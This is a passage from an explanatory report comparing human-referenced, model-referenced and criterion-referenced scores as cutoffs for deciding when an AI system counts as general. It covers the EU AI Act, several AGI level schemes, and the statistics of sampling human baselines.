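# Human-referenced and model-referenced scores as cutoffs for AI generality

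## What a generality cutoff is and what a score can be compared with

A generality cutoff is the point at which a rule or definition counts an AI system as general rather than narrow. A chess program is narrow because it does only one thing, however well, while a language model that drafts contracts, fixes code and explains tax forms is general. Many systems fall in between, so a rule that puts duties on the makers of general systems has to specify where those duties start. The European Union's AI Act contains such a rule, and several definitions of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) draw a similar line without legal force.

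Setting a generality cutoff requires a measurement, and a test score measures very little until an evaluator compares it with something else. The score is human-referenced if the evaluator compares it with the results of a defined group of people, model-referenced if with other AI models, and criterion-referenced if with a fixed description of what must be done, regardless of who else can do it. The choice matters because the same system can be general under one comparison and narrow under another.

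### How well, and over how many tasks

People use the word "general" for a mix of two quantities, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a given task, and generality is how many different tasks it does well. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for grading progress towards AGI, describes generality as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. Counting the tasks a system does well therefore requires choosing that level first.

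Suppose a model takes ten tests, each on a different kind of task, and scores 90, 85, 80, 72, 68, 66, 64, 61, 55 and 40. The model is competent at eight of the ten kinds of task if competence starts at 60 points, but at only four if competence starts at 70. The pass mark is the score that counts as competent on one test or scale, and the model has no definite breadth until someone sets that mark.

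An evaluator must also decide how many passes a system needs to count as general. Alternatively, the evaluator can average the scores and apply one pass mark to the average, which lets a strong result make up for a weak one. Both methods require some basis for choosing the score that counts as "competent."

### The undefined word in the AI Act

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into a variety of other products. A company that puts such a model on the European market must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The definition includes both performance ("competently") and generality ("wide range"), but gives no number for either.

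The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) acknowledge that the definition lacks specific criteria that a company could check its model against, and call a precise list of required capabilities and tasks "not feasible". The Commission uses the amount of computation that went into training instead of a test of competence. It presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP, the elementary arithmetic steps of a computer) and if it can generate language, or images or video from text. Training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data takes roughly that much computation, and the figure of a billion comes from one of the Act's recitals.

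Computation is useful as a criterion because a company can estimate it without testing the model. The Commission still calls it an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", and allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion, since it generates text, but it is not general-purpose if transcribing is all it can do competently. A model below the threshold is general-purpose if, exceptionally, it performs a wide range of tasks competently. So in the hard cases a company still has to decide what "competently" means, and the computation criterion doesn't help it do so.

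This is a current legal problem, though perhaps a small one for the biggest developers, whose models are general on any reading. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission enforces the duties from 2 August 2026, with fines if necessary. The FAQ also states that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission will need a pass mark if it uses benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks for comparing AI models) to decide which models are general-purpose, an option it keeps open in a footnote to the guidelines.

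*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, outlines how such a test could work. It treats "competently" and "wide range" as separate questions. It scores a model in four areas of cognition: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning. The score in each area is the highest level of task difficulty the model can handle. The study then applies different pass marks to fifteen language models.

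Which models count as general depends mostly on the pass mark. Of the fifteen models, eight have average scores that pass at 3.0, four pass at 4.0, and only OpenAI's o1 passes at 4.5. Replacing the ordinary average with the harmonic mean, which gives more weight to weak areas, doesn't change any of these results. Burden and colleagues say 4.0 seems about right because it includes the models that users already think of as general, such as GPT-4o. But GPT-4o averages 3.90 in their table, so that mark excludes their own example, while a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters passes with 4.13. They don't recommend a threshold and leave the choice to the authorities.

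### Glaser's two kinds of standard

Educational testers had the same difficulty, and in 1963 the American psychologist Robert Glaser named two ways of interpreting a score. A norm-referenced measure depends on "a relative standard" (quoted in Fulcher and Svalberg, 2013, *Limited aspects of reality*), which is the performance of other test-takers. A criterion-referenced measure depends on "an absolute standard of quality", which is the task itself.

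James Popham, a specialist in educational measurement, explains where the idea came from in ASCD's *Criterion-Referenced Measurement* (2014). During the Second World War, Glaser tested trainees for bomber crews and compared each trainee's score with those of earlier trainees, the norm group. This worked well because the air force wanted the best people for a few places. He later took up programmed instruction, in which teachers kept revising their materials until nearly every student learned the lesson. Nearly all the scores were then close to the maximum, so ranking them was pointless. Teachers could still usefully report what the students were able to do.

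Popham gives the example of a spelling test that samples from a list of 250 hard words. A student gets 90% right. The criterion-referenced interpretation is that she has mastered about 90% of the list. The norm-referenced interpretation depends on how the norm group spelled, and might put her at the 78th percentile, the 98th, or the 30th. Because the same score on the same test supports both, Popham insists that only the interpretation of a score is norm-referenced or criterion-referenced, never the test. Similarly, a single AI benchmark can serve all three comparisons, so knowing which benchmark a rule uses isn't enough to know what the rule requires.

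Livingston (1980), in *Comments on criterion-referenced testing*, points out that Glaser's 1963 article refers both to an absolute standard and to describing the behaviour that belongs to each point on a scale of achievement. The article does not clearly separate the two, and the difference matters for cutoffs. Glaser and a colleague had used the example of machinists, who can be apprentices, journeymen or masters. An examiner can list what each grade can do without deciding which grade a factory should hire. Fulcher and Svalberg stress that a cut score was not part of the original idea, and they regard the later use of "criterion" to mean "cut score" as a corruption of it.

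A legal cutoff needs a cut score, so setting one requires both establishing what the scores mean and deciding which score is enough. It still helps to treat these as separate steps. A pass mark of 70 points, even one not derived from a ranking, is criterion-referenced only if the test's tasks represent a described body of work, so that 70 points means a known share of that work. Someone must then argue that this share is enough.

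### People or models, frozen or rolling

Glaser compared trainees with other trainees, but someone testing an AI model can choose either people or other models as the reference group (those whose results the score is compared with). Burden and colleagues considered both and preferred people because they thought a population of models would be less representative of general-purpose intelligence. They offer no data for this, and they acknowledge that human results for individual questions are often missing. For its stricter tier of "systemic risk" models, the AI Act instead compares capabilities with those of the most advanced models.

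Reference groups also differ in whether their membership changes over time. The rule-maker fixes a frozen group once and never changes it, while a rolling group takes in new people or new models as evaluators measure them. The distinction may seem minor for people, since a new sample of adults will often score much like the last one. It matters more for models, because developers release new ones every month and these tend to be better.

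Whether a model meets a cutoff can depend on what its score is compared with. Suppose a model scores 66 out of 100 on a test, and a sample of skilled adults averaged 60, with a standard deviation of 12 (a measure of how widely their scores spread around the average). The model is 6 points, or half a standard deviation, above the adults' average. If their scores follow a bell curve, the model is near their 69th percentile, meaning that about 69% of them scored lower. But it is 4 points below a pass mark of 70.

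Among AI models, it ranks 6th of 20. Over the next year, developers release ten more models, nine of which score higher than 66, and the model drops to 15th of 30.

| What counts as competent | Now | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| At least the median of the sampled skilled adults | Yes, 69th percentile | Yes, 69th percentile |
| At least 70 points | No | No |
| Top third of all models measured so far | Yes, 6th of 20 | No, 15th of 30 |
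| Top third of the original 20 models | Yes, 6th of 20 | Yes, 6th of 20 |

The model answers the same questions correctly in both years, but it loses its status under the rolling rule because the score needed to place in the top third has risen above 66. The rule now requires more capability even though its wording hasn't changed, which this report calls drift.

The frozen groups behave differently because freezing turns a relative standard into a fixed score on one particular test. Once the list of models is closed, "top third of the original 20" means sixth place or better, and sixth place is 66 points. Likewise, once the sample of adults is closed, "the median skilled adult" means 60 points. The 60 still differs from the 70 in how it is justified, since the 60 comes from how certain people performed, while the 70 needs an argument about the work itself.

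### The difficulty of the test

All of these verdicts assume a particular test, and 66 points might deserve a different verdict on another. Burden (2024) had already raised this problem in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, observing that a system with 80% is probably better than one with 50%, but that neither is much good if the questions were trivially easy. He wants evaluators to infer a capability that stays the same when the mix of easy and hard questions changes, which requires some account of how ability and difficulty together produce a score.

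The usual account is an S-shaped response curve:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here P is the chance of success, C the ability of the test-taker, D the difficulty of the task, α the slope, and e the constant 2.718. Ability and difficulty share one scale, and for a given slope the chance of success depends only on the gap between them. When they are equal, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. With a slope of 1, a model succeeds 73% of the time when its ability is one unit above the difficulty, 88% when it is two units above, and 27% when it is one unit below. The curve is nearly flat far from the middle, so moving from four units above to five adds only about one percentage point.

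A larger α makes the curve steeper. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula to the score on a whole benchmark, where the slope reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are all about equally hard, a small gain in ability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most.

On this curve, again with a slope of 1, the 66-point model's ability is 0.66 units above the difficulty of the test (the match between the two numbers is a coincidence). With the same ability, it would score about 84 on a test one unit easier, which clears the 70-point mark, and about 42 on a test one unit harder, which falls well short of it. Applying a pass mark in points to a different test therefore requires knowing how hard both tests are.

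Evaluators usually define a model's ability as the difficulty at which it succeeds 50% of the time. Burden and colleagues follow this tradition, which they trace to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in 1937. The 50% point is convenient because the curve of success rate against difficulty is steepest there, so small differences in ability show up most clearly. The threshold has to be higher when a model can succeed by guessing. On questions with four options, random guessing already gets 25%, so the midpoint of the curve moves up to 62.5%.

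However, 50% is an odd threshold for "competently", since few people would call a translator competent who failed on half of all documents. Requiring 80% success on the same tasks would raise the ability a model needs by 1.39 units at a slope of 1, and the formula can't determine which of the two thresholds "competently" requires.

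## Percentiles of skilled adults and other human yardsticks

The best-known scale for grading AI systems against people is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris and colleagues published in 2023 and revised in September 2025. It separates performance from generality and divides performance into levels.

| Level | Required performance |
|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None (ordinary software, such as a calculator) |
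| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4: Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans |

Each level has a narrow and a general version. AlphaFold is Superhuman but narrow, because it only predicts the shapes of proteins. A general system must reach the level on most of a wide range of non-physical tasks, including metacognitive ones (managing one's own thinking) such as learning a new skill. A "Competent AGI" therefore does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and may do much better on some.

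Competent AGI is the obvious generality cutoff on this scale. Morris and colleagues think this level best matches many older definitions of AGI, and that reaching it may bring rapid social change. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT and its competitors one level lower, as Emerging AGI. Those models wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level but were Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics.

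The percentiles are based only on adults who have the relevant skill. An evaluator grading a model's English writing, for example, compares it with writing by adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues seem to forget this when they rate the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it produces better images than most people can draw. Under their definition, it would have to beat 90% of the people who can draw.

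### What the levels leave open

Morris and colleagues don't provide a test. They leave open which tasks belong on the list, how many a system must pass, and whether some tasks, such as the metacognitive ones, should be required.

The definition requires a model to pass "most" tasks, which could mean 51 on a list of 100. But Morris and colleagues expect the required share to end up very high, though probably below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. A model that passes 70 tasks would be a Competent AGI if "most" means a simple majority, but probably not if it means a very high share.

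"Levels of AGI" also leaves open whether the people used for comparison may have tools, including AI tools, and suggests that the answer may depend on the task. For a self-driving car, the useful comparison is probably a driver with modern safety technology, because that is the realistic alternative. The paper proposes a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, so what the cutoff requires would change over time. A rule-maker who wanted to use Competent AGI as a legal cutoff would have to settle these questions first.

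### The same percentile is a different height on each task

Even with a complete task list, the standard for "Competent" would vary by task, because each task has its own reference group. For example, the median adult who can do graduate mathematics is much more unusual than the median adult who can write English.

A little arithmetic shows how large the difference is. Let s be the share of all adults who have a skill, and p the required percentile among them, written as a fraction. Assume that everyone with the skill does better at the task than everyone without it. The people above the pass mark are then the top part of the skilled group, which is s(1 − p) of all adults, and the share of all adults below the mark is:

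1 − s(1 − p)

Suppose 95% of adults in some country can write English and 0.5% can do graduate mathematics. (These shares are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values.) The levels then correspond to the following percentiles of all adults:

| Level | English writing | Graduate mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | 52.5 | 99.75 |
| Expert | 90.5 | 99.95 |
| Exceptional | 99.05 | 99.995 |

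Fewer adults here reach the Competent level in graduate mathematics than reach the Exceptional level in writing. Out of 10,000 adults, 4,750 write at the Competent level or above, and 25 do graduate mathematics at that level. An evaluator who counts the tasks a model passes at "Competent" gives writing and graduate mathematics the same weight.

Separate groups are still useful because the median of all adults on a graduate mathematics exam is about zero, so a model could beat it with one correct answer. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) has this problem but does not mention it. It describes Competent AGI as the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, without the word "skilled", although it shares two authors with *Levels of AGI* and also comes mostly from Google DeepMind. Leaving out "skilled" hardly affects the pass mark for writing, but it removes nearly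 the whole requirement for graduate mathematics.

Keeping the word "skilled" means that someone has to decide who qualifies. If the group for mathematics includes everyone who passed a university course in it, say 5% of adults, the Competent mark falls from the 99.75th percentile of all adults to the 97.5th. Whoever divides up the tasks also sets the pass marks, perhaps without noticing. If "mathematics" is one task, its group is broad, but if topology and number theory are separate tasks, each has a group of specialists and a higher median.

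### Three tasks that percentiles handle badly

A percentile works best with a large group of people whose scores differ. Some tasks don't have one.

If only 40 living people can read an ancient script, a Competent model has to read it at least as well as 20 of them, and an Expert model at least as well as 36. An Exceptional model would have to match 99% of them, which is 39.6 people, so in practice all 40. The top two levels then differ only in whether the model ties with the best reader or beats her. With so few readers, the death of two or three of the best could also lower the standard for Expert.

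No person can do some tasks, such as the examples Morris and colleagues give of decoding thoughts from brain signals and communicating with animals. Because nobody has the skill, there is no median to compare with, and levels 2 to 4 mean nothing. Morris and colleagues define any system that can do such a task at all as Superhuman, because it outperforms every human. But this gives the same rating to a program that interprets whale calls correctly 5% of the time and to one that succeeds 95% of the time, and only a fixed description of the task could distinguish them.

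At the other extreme, nearly everyone does some tasks perfectly, such as naming the missing letter in "do_r". Suppose 97 out of 100 adults answer all 50 such questions correctly. The 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles are then all 50 out of 50. A model with a perfect score is Competent, Expert and Exceptional at once, but a single wrong answer would put it below Competent. No model can be Superhuman on this test, because none can outscore the people who got everything right. If the evaluator doesn't count ties and includes only the people whom the model strictly outperforms, the perfect model lands at the 3rd percentile, because it beats only three of the 100 people.

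### A well-educated adult

One alternative is to compare AI with the same imagined person on every task. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of "a well-educated adult". Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results. Ten broad abilities count for 10% each, and a total of 100% means AGI.

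| Ability (at most 10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
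| Total | 27% | 57% |

Later models don't seem to have official scores. The web page that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition lists only these two, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still uses scores from the 2025 work. A regulator who wanted to use this definition now would have to test the current models first.

The definition refers to a person, but the scoring mostly uses fixed pass marks. For full marks in science, for example, a model must be proficient in two of physics, chemistry and biology, which means scoring 5, the top grade, on the relevant Advanced Placement exams. American secondary-school students take these exams after university-level courses, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that a 5 often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of test-takers or better. In algebra, a score above 90% on a set of competition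 problems earns full marks. In writing, the pass mark is 4 out of 6 on the essay section of an American entrance exam for graduate school.

So the well-educated adult in the definition is rather exceptional. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered all the tested abilities, not simply someone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably score well below 100%. It is hard to say how far below without giving the whole battery to a sample of them, and the pass marks don't come from such a sample. In educational testing terms, the score is closer to criterion-referenced than its name suggests.

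This has the advantage that the pass marks don't move when the skilled group changes. But Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect different graders to make their own estimates. That is acceptable in research but awkward in a rule, because a company and a regulator might grade the same model differently. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the total score can mislead. A system with 90% overall but 0% for long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the whole profile of scores.

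### A representative sample of adults

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose that evaluators test real people. Like *Levels of AGI*, the paper comes from Google DeepMind, and three people contributed to both. It divides cognition into ten faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, executive functions such as planning, problem solving, and social cognition.

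Evaluators first test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty, using questions that developers haven't seen. They then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (a high-school diploma in the United States). Finally, they calculate what percentage of the sample the system outperforms in each faculty. Burnell and colleagues chose this group because they wanted a wide range of people who had the knowledge and abilities that usually develop through schooling and adult life.

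The result is a profile of ten percentiles. Burnell and colleagues describe three patterns:

- A system below the median in one or more faculties has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle with some real work.
- A system above the median in all ten is likely to do well in many real situations.
- A system at the 99th percentile in all ten can match almost anyone in the sample.

They say that a system that falls behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence, though they don't define a pass mark for AGI. This is a stricter standard than passing "most" tasks.

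Because everyone belongs to the same sample, the 50th percentile refers to the same group of people in every faculty. That removes the problem of different heights but brings back the problem of rare skills, because the median adult with a high-school diploma can't program and knows little law. Burnell and colleagues want each faculty to include both easy tasks and tasks that test the limits of human ability, so that people's scores spread out. This should work well for attention or memory, but it helps little with professional knowledge, where the median stays low whatever the mix of questions.

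The paper's three profiles describe hypothetical systems, because good tests for several faculties didn't yet exist. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, a blog post announcing the paper, Burnell and Kelly (2026) offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a still wider reference group, the whole population of the world. Its scale assigns each question the level L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of people who could answer it and B is the base of the logarithm. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. In the invented country above, Competent writing would be at level 0.3 and Competent graduate mathematics at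 level 2.6, a difference that the shared label "Competent" hides.

Nobody has tested the whole world, so Romero and colleagues start from real results, such as those of international school tests, and have a language model estimate how everyone else would do, given differences in age, schooling and other factors. They check the method by using a subgroup's results to predict those of the full sample. This check is reasonable, but it can't show that the estimates hold for people unlike anyone in the samples. A task that no human can do is a problem here too, because p is then zero and the level is infinite.

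### One model, three verdicts

An invented example shows how much the choice of yardstick matters. A model takes five tests, each marked out of 100. For simplicity, all three yardsticks use the same tests, although the real proposals use different tests and combine their results in more complicated ways.

| Test | Model | Median adult with the skill | Median adult with upper secondary education | Pass mark for a "well-educated adult" |
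|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay writing | 78 | 65 | 62 | 70 |
| Programming | 72 | 60 | 2 | 50 |
| Mathematics | 74 | 70 | 35 | 80 |
| Contract law | 55 | 70 | 15 | 50 |
| Remembering last week's conversations | 5 | 80 | 80 | 75 |

Under *Levels of AGI*, the model passes in writing, programming and mathematics. That is three of the five tests, so it is a Competent AGI if "most" means a majority, but not if it means something like 90%. Under *A Definition of AGI*, it passes in writing, programming and law, scores 60%, and is not an AGI. It scores above the representative sample's median on four tests, but its memory score puts it among the systems with significant weaknesses.

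Which yardsticks a model fails depends on where its weaknesses are. Suppose the developer now gives the model a working memory for past conversations, and its score on the last test rises to 85. It passes four of the five tests under *Levels of AGI* and scores 80% under *A Definition of AGI*. It passes every test only against the representative sample, where it is above the median on all five, even though it is still worse at contract law than the median lawyer.

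People can also combine the wording of one definition with the lower demands of another. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, examines the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim holds only under a definition based purely on task performance. It fails under the psychometric approach of Hendrycks and colleagues, which gives the phrase "well-educated adult" a demanding meaning. Aguilera Briones alone selected and scored the definitions, so the exercise is more an illustration than a measurement. But it shows that a rule would have to specify the tasks and testing conditions as well as the reference group.

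### Why compare AI with people at all?

Although it is hard to choose which people to compare AI with, the OECD defends the comparison in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025), which rates AI on nine scales of five levels each. It argues that a benchmark result alone means little to a non-specialist, whereas a comparison with human abilities can help a government see which occupations AI might affect. It also argues that human abilities are relatively fixed, so the scale stays informative until AI exceeds all of them. Genewein and colleagues are more cautious about this, since better education and technology make people more capable, and they tie their own definition to today's humans.

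The OECD criticises "outperforms 100% of humans" as abstract and hard to measure. However, it admits that its own scales compare AI with average people in some places and with experts in others, and that it relies on expert judgement where no tests exist.

The argument about work is the most convincing, but it supports some human yardsticks better than others. A law firm considering a model wants to know how it compares with lawyers, not with the median adult, so the skilled-adult percentile is the right measure for this purpose. The percentile sets a higher bar on some tasks than on others, which is acceptable here because jobs differ in what they demand. This variation becomes a defect in a generality cutoff, which counts passes across tasks to decide how general a system is.

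Even a good percentile doesn't show that a model can replace anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues say their score doesn't directly predict automation, and Burnell and colleagues want separate tests of complete workflows before anyone deploys a system. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that humans aren't general in any formal sense, because their competence fits the particular tasks of their environment and culture. This is a serious objection to a theory of intelligence, but it matters less to a regulator, who is mostly concerned with tasks that people do.

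A more practical objection is that what is hard for people may not be hard for AI. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, gave more than 20 language models questions from American medical licensing exams, Cambridge English tests and the SAT, a university entrance exam. Trials with real students had shown how hard each question was for people. The models' predictions of this difficulty had an average rank correlation of 0.28 with the real figures (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). Li and colleagues also measured how hard each question was for the models, based on which models answered it correctly. This measure agreed with human difficulty even less than the predictions did, and many questions that were hard for students were trivial for the models.

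Part of this could be an artefact, because results give little information about a question's difficulty when nearly every model answers it correctly. But *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other benchmarks. On ARC, a set of school science questions, difficulty for models correlates only weakly with human-based measures of difficulty. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test covering many subjects, the correlation is mostly absent or negative.

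*Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems* (2026) compares the relative difficulty of individual puzzles for people and for three AI models. Averaged over five kinds of puzzle, the correlation with people is 0.59 for GPT, 0.62 for Gemini and 0.72 for Claude. The models' correlations with each other are similar, at 0.60 to 0.72. The correlation with people varies a lot by kind of puzzle. It is at least 0.77 for every model on puzzles about placing rooks on a chessboard, but only 0.17 for GPT on Sudoku, with an uncertainty interval from −0.32 to 0.58. Romero and colleagues also argue that human and AI errors are correlated when difficulty is measured well, citing work on addition and anagrams.

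These results are compatible. Within one kind of task, people and models often struggle with the same items, especially when puzzles get harder because they need more steps. But exam questions can be hard for people because they require obscure facts, which a model may have seen many times in training. Across different kinds of task, human difficulty is a poor guide to what models find hard. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics, including competition problems, but zero for storing new long-term memories, which includes remembering what someone said yesterday.

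A human percentile can still be accurate for the task that the evaluator measured, even though tasks that are hard for people may not be hard for a model, and vice versa. But this difference limits what anyone can conclude about other tasks. An employer can safely assume that a person who passes a hard law exam can remember yesterday's meeting, but an evaluator has to test whether an AI model can. A human-referenced generality cutoff therefore needs a much broader set of tests than anyone would give a person, including many on tasks that people find too easy to be worth testing.

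## How the human baseline is sampled and how precise it is

An evaluator can place a model at the 69th percentile of skilled adults only after a sample of skilled adults has taken the same test. That sample's results are the human baseline. Collecting one is slow and expensive, and AI researchers often do it badly. According to Romero and colleagues, a 2025 review of human baselines by Wei and colleagues found that researchers commonly used small samples or recruited whoever was easy to reach, gave people and models different sets of questions, and reported results without any measure of uncertainty. Romero and colleagues add that the participants are often graduate students, the researchers' own collaborators, or crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online).

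### Recruiting people and giving them the same test

Burden and colleagues suggest recruiting through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and screening participants by education or technical background before the test. They also want evaluators to record each participant's education and experience so that researchers can later correct for a skewed sample. If two studies tested different groups but shared some questions, researchers can use those questions to link the two sets of results statistically, a method called equating.

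Participants also need a reason to try. People who earn a flat fee may rush, and careless work makes the model look better than it is. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, was more careful than most. Professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other participants, and reviewers checked recordings of their screens and audio for cheating.

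The study kept 286 of about 460 attempts, all of them successful, because the aim was to measure how long each task takes a person who can do it. Calculating a percentile would require the failed attempts too. Someone who gives up after six hours belongs near the bottom of the distribution, and leaving that person out raises the typical professional's score.

Many researchers compare models with human results from older studies instead of giving people and models the same questions. *CogArena* (2026), a set of behavioural experiments for AI agents, takes nearly all its human baselines from published studies. It calculates most of them directly from the original participants' data, which is better than copying averages out of a paper. However, the images in its visual recognition task are probably easier than the photographs in the original study. People would probably beat the borrowed baseline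 on these images, so the agents look better than they should. The developers acknowledge this and plan to test people on all ten tasks.

The average human score isn't enough to calculate a model's percentile. Burden and colleagues give the example of two tests on which people average 50%. On one, everybody scores 50%, and on the other, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. A model that scores 60% beats everyone on the first test but only 60% of people on the second. The evaluator therefore needs each participant's score, or at least the whole distribution.

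*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, and how the developers recruited them. It also asks what time and resources the participants had and how the human test differed from the model's. Without these details, a reader can't tell which group a "human baseline" describes.

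### How many people a percentile needs

The standard formula for a percentile rank appears in *UK population norms for the modified dental anxiety scale with percentile calculator*, a study of how much people fear the dentist:

percentile rank = 100 × (m + 0.5k) / N

Here m is the number of people who scored lower than the model, k is the number with the same score, and N is the sample size. Each tie counts as half a win. On the missing-letter test described earlier, where 97 of 100 adults get full marks, a perfect model is at the 51.5th percentile. That seems more reasonable than the 3rd or the 99th, though a model that makes a single mistake is still at the 3rd percentile or lower.

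A percentile rank is just a proportion multiplied by 100, so it has the same kind of sampling error as an opinion poll. If p is the proportion of people the model beats and n is the number of people in the sample, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. With a sample of 30 people and a model at the median, the standard error is √(0.25/30), or 0.091, so the margin is about 18 percentile points either way. For a model at the 90th percentile, the margin is about 11 points.

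| People in the sample | Margin at the 50th percentile | Margin at the 90th percentile | People expected above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±18 | ±11 | 0.3 |
| 100 | ±10 | ±6 | 1 |
| 300 | ±6 | ±3 | 3 |
| 1,000 | ±3 | ±2 | 10 |

The model that scored 66 stood at the 69th percentile of skilled adults, but if the sample had only 30 people, its true percentile could plausibly be anywhere from the 52nd to the 86th. The model is probably "Competent" on Morris and colleagues' scale, but we couldn't tell whether it is close to "Expert". Halving this margin of error would require a sample four times as large.

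Psychologists who set norms for ordinary tests use far larger samples. *Improving confidence intervals for normed test scores* simulated the process and found that about 1,000 people gave reasonable precision, with only minor gains from 2,000. With a baseline of two people and no ties, a score can only fall at the 0th, 50th or 100th percentile. Two people can be enough to show that a task is possible, but they are too few to estimate a percentile.

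The simple formula is unreliable when p is close to 0 or 1. If a model beats all 30 people, p is 1 and the standard error is zero, which wrongly implies certainty that nobody could beat the model. *National Norms and Differential Item Functioning Tests of the Parent-Report MFQ*, which sets norms for a questionnaire about children's moods, uses the Agresti-Coull method instead, which in effect adds about two wins and two losses to the data before calculating the margin. For a model that beats all 30 people, this method gives a range from about the 87th percentile to the 100th, so the model might not be at the Expert level.

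High pass marks require especially large samples. If the pass mark is the true 99th percentile, the evaluator needs to test about 100 people to expect even one to score above it. With 30 people, there is a 74% chance that nobody will, which would leave the evaluator with no data above the pass mark.

Using the highest score in the sample as the pass mark is worse still. Burnell and colleagues consider requiring a system to match the highest human score on every faculty, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also depends on how many people took the test. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 12, the best of 30 people will score about 85 on average, and the best of 1,000 about 99, so a developer could get a model rated "Superhuman" by testing fewer people.

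Sampling errors also matter more when a generality cutoff requires a pass on every test. Suppose a model must reach the human median in each of Burnell and colleagues' ten faculties, and its true score is at the 60th percentile in all of them. If the evaluator compares it with a separate sample of 30 people for each faculty, the model has about a 10% chance of beating fewer than half the sample in any one faculty, and about a 64% chance of doing so in at least one. A model that should pass will therefore usually fail. Testing the same people in all ten faculties, as Burnell and colleagues propose, would lower the 64% somewhat, because the errors would tend to occur together. With 1,000 people per faculty, the problem almost disappears.

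### Tasks that almost nobody can do

Like Romero and colleagues, Burden and colleagues want to define a question's difficulty by the share of people who succeed at it. A few dozen responses are enough for an easy question. Confirming that only 1 in 100,000 people would succeed takes about 100,000 people, which Burden and colleagues call clearly infeasible, and there would still be a 37% chance that none of them succeeded. They suggest three workarounds, each of which replaces missing data with an assumption.

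An evaluator could test people on moderately hard questions, fit a curve to their success rates, and extend the curve to harder questions. This assumes that the curve keeps its shape where there are no data. The S-shaped curve introduced earlier, with a slope of 1.7, never differs by more than about one percentage point from the curve that a bell-shaped distribution of ability would produce. Data from a few hundred people couldn't distinguish the two. But where the bell-shaped distribution implies a success rate of 1 in 100,000, the S-shaped curve implies about 1 in 1,400. These estimates differ by a factor of 70, and the choice of curve is based on mathematical convenience.

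A language model can also pick out the questions that look extremely hard, so that human experts answer only those. This saves a lot of testing if the model can predict what people find hard. The weak correlation of 0.28 that Li and colleagues found on exam questions suggests that it often can't, at least without the detailed scoring instructions that Burden and colleagues use.

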